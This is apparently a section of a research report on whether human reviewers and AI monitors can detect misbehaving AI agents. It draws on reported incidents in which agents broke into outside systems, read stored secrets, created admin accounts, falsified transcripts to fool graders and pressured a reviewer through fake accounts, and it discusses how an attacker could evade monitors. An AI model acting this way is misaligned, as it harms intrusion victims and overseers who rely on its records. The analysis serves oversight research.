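Other incidents took longer to surface. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches by its models dating back to April, although it may have discovered them earlier. These dates give some idea of the delays but don't show whether a person or a program noticed first.

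### What so few cases can show

We can't calculate a conditional catch rate from these incidents. Someone or something noticed every incident that a company has disclosed, so the detection rate among them is always 100%, no matter how many others went unnoticed. The unnoticed incidents also probably differ from the disclosed ones, because an intrusion that crashes a server or leaves a victim is more likely to come to light than one that quietly copies a file.

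Published cases could omit problems that nobody caught, but they could also understate how often people catch problems early. If a reviewer stops an agent after its first suspicious command, there may be no incident to announce. Published cases also overstate the role of outside parties if companies are more likely to publish an incident when another organisation already knows about it.

The six rows aren't independent tests either. They come from one series of events at one company, and people's failure to see the importance of the message board in June made later misses more likely. The incidents are better evidence of how detection can fail than of how often it does.

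### Agents that hide

The July agents did try to deceive, but mainly to fool the program that scored their exercises. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved each exercise as intended, so they looked for ways to falsify or delete the record. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

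The agents also discussed their plans openly in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how well people would detect an AI that was trying to hide. If people took weeks to grasp the importance of agents that wrote down what they were doing, more secretive agents might have gone unnoticed for longer.

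The laboratory evidence is also inconclusive. As described earlier, people and GPT-5-mini tended to miss different deceptive transcripts, but neither was good at spotting sabotage. The transcripts were fixed in advance, so the AI agents in them couldn't respond to a reviewer's questions or change their behaviour after a failed attempt.

An AI that can talk to its reviewer can also try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI could be more persuasive than people who persuade for a living. That finding concerns changing people's opinions, whereas a security analyst who is urged to ignore a log entry can check it. Still, the student who spotted the malicious open-source change began to doubt himself when the agent argued with him through fake accounts. An organisation can reduce this risk by having reviewers examine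 the records without discussing them with the agent that produced them.

### Reviewing at machine speed

The Hugging Face intrusion consisted of roughly 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and says the analysis took hours instead of days.

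Suppose a company has five reviewers who each work eight hours a day, which gives them 2,400 minutes between them.

| Agent actions per day | Time per action if they review everything | Share they can review at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1 minute | 100% |
| 24,000 | 6 seconds | 10% |
| 240,000 | 0.6 seconds | 1% |

If these reviewers had seen only the attack on Hugging Face, they would have had an average of 37 seconds per action. noze reports that most of the attack took place on a single day, when they would have had at most about 16 seconds per action. Defenders also have to find the attack among ordinary activity.

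Even the investigators who came in afterwards couldn't read everything. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. The agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. If the three had divided these up and done nothing else for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each, and no time for the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. They delegated much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". This was probably unavoidable, but human investigators may then miss whatever the models miss when selecting and summarising the evidence.

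In ordinary software development, the volume of code to review can gradually outgrow the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

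The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. We calculated the table from these figures, starting with 100 pull requests before the company set its target.

| | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
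| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People did more reviewing than before, but there were too many AI-written pull requests for them to keep up, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers still scrutinised AI's work. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more comments from people and were no less likely to get a human review.

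The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which suggests quality didn't suddenly collapse. But developers won't reverse a change because of a flaw nobody has noticed. The study's measures also miss defects and security incidents, as He and colleagues acknowledge, so it shows that human scrutiny decreased but not how many flaws got through as a result.

Approval requests create a similar problem. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. This may be a sign of fatigue, but the approval rate alone can't show that, because careful reviewers would also approve most requests if few were harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who rejects only harmful requests would approve 99.9%. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a more useful figure, and a company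 could measure it by planting harmful requests.

### The shrinking remainder

As an AI improves, its remaining misses are increasingly ones that are hard for people too, so human reviewers can catch a smaller share of them even if their own ability never changes. This is one form of the complementarity drift described earlier.

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of plain threats and 20% of obscure ones. The table shows the same reviewer checking three successive versions of an AI.

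| AI version | Plain threats it misses | Obscure threats it misses | Caught by the reviewer | Conditional catch rate | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Second | 10 | 40 | 16 of 50 | 32% | 34 |
| Third | 0 | 20 | 4 of 20 | 20% | 16 |

The organisation is safer with each version, because fewer threats get past both checks. But the reviewer now adds four detections instead of 50 for the same work, and the threats will be harder to find because they are rarer. An organisation that measured the catch rate only with the first version would greatly overestimate how much protection the second check provides.

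The argument depends on which errors disappear first. If developers fixed only the obscure misses and left all 50 plain ones, the reviewer would catch 80% of what remained. Models still make some mistakes that people rarely make, but developers can find many of those automatically, so the catch rate seems more likely to fall than to rise. The best test would be to have the same reviewers judge the misses of successive models.

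The gap may widen further when the AI being watched is more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. It measures capability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points below their opponent should score about 9%. The paper then estimates how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if a chain of models, each somewhat stronger than the last, checked one another.

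| Contest | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The overseers in these contests were language models, so the percentages don't measure how well people would do. People may also have evidence that the stronger system lacks. Still, the same gap in general ability hurt overseers much less in debate than in finding hidden code, so an overseer's prospects depend on the task as well as on how capable the opponent is.

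### Whether a few people can still be enough

One reply to the problem of volume is that people can set limits in advance, investigate alerts and stop an entire run instead of inspecting every action. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. When an alert pages its safety, security and research teams, the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

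This reverses the default that failed on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody thought they needed to stop it. It could also have helped on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, starting about two hours and 40 minutes after the alert.

People who respond only to alerts can't catch what the monitor misses. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the company expanded that monitoring after learning what this attack looked like. The next attack may look different, so some people still need to search for problems without waiting for an alert.

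Another reply is that an attacker has to deceive two very different checkers, but this helps less if the attacker knows what they miss. In the first section's example, the AI misses 10% of attacks and an independent reviewer misses 30%, so an attacker who picked a method at random would get past both 3% of the time. An attacker who knew which methods the AI misses would succeed 30% of the time, and one who also knew what the reviewer misses would almost always succeed.

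The human check therefore helps most when attackers can't practise against it. An AI agent might be able to rehearse against a model similar to the defender, but rehearsing against a company's own analysts without alerting them would be harder. This advantage weakens if the analysts follow a predictable routine or the agent learned enough in training to predict human reactions.

A long campaign also gives people many chances to notice something. If reviewers examined a random 1% of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, they would see 176. Even with only a 2% chance of recognising each one as part of an attack, they would have about a 97% chance of recognising at least one. This assumes that the chance of recognising each action is independent of the others. If 40% of campaigns were disguised so well that reviewers would recognise nothing in them, the chance of detection could never exceed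 60%, however many actions they read.

One discovery can be enough for people to shut down the whole operation. Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. The company also blocked ExploitGym from running, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved. OpenAI had a similar opportunity in May, more than six weeks before the break-in, when staff noticed the message board, but the agents kept using it.
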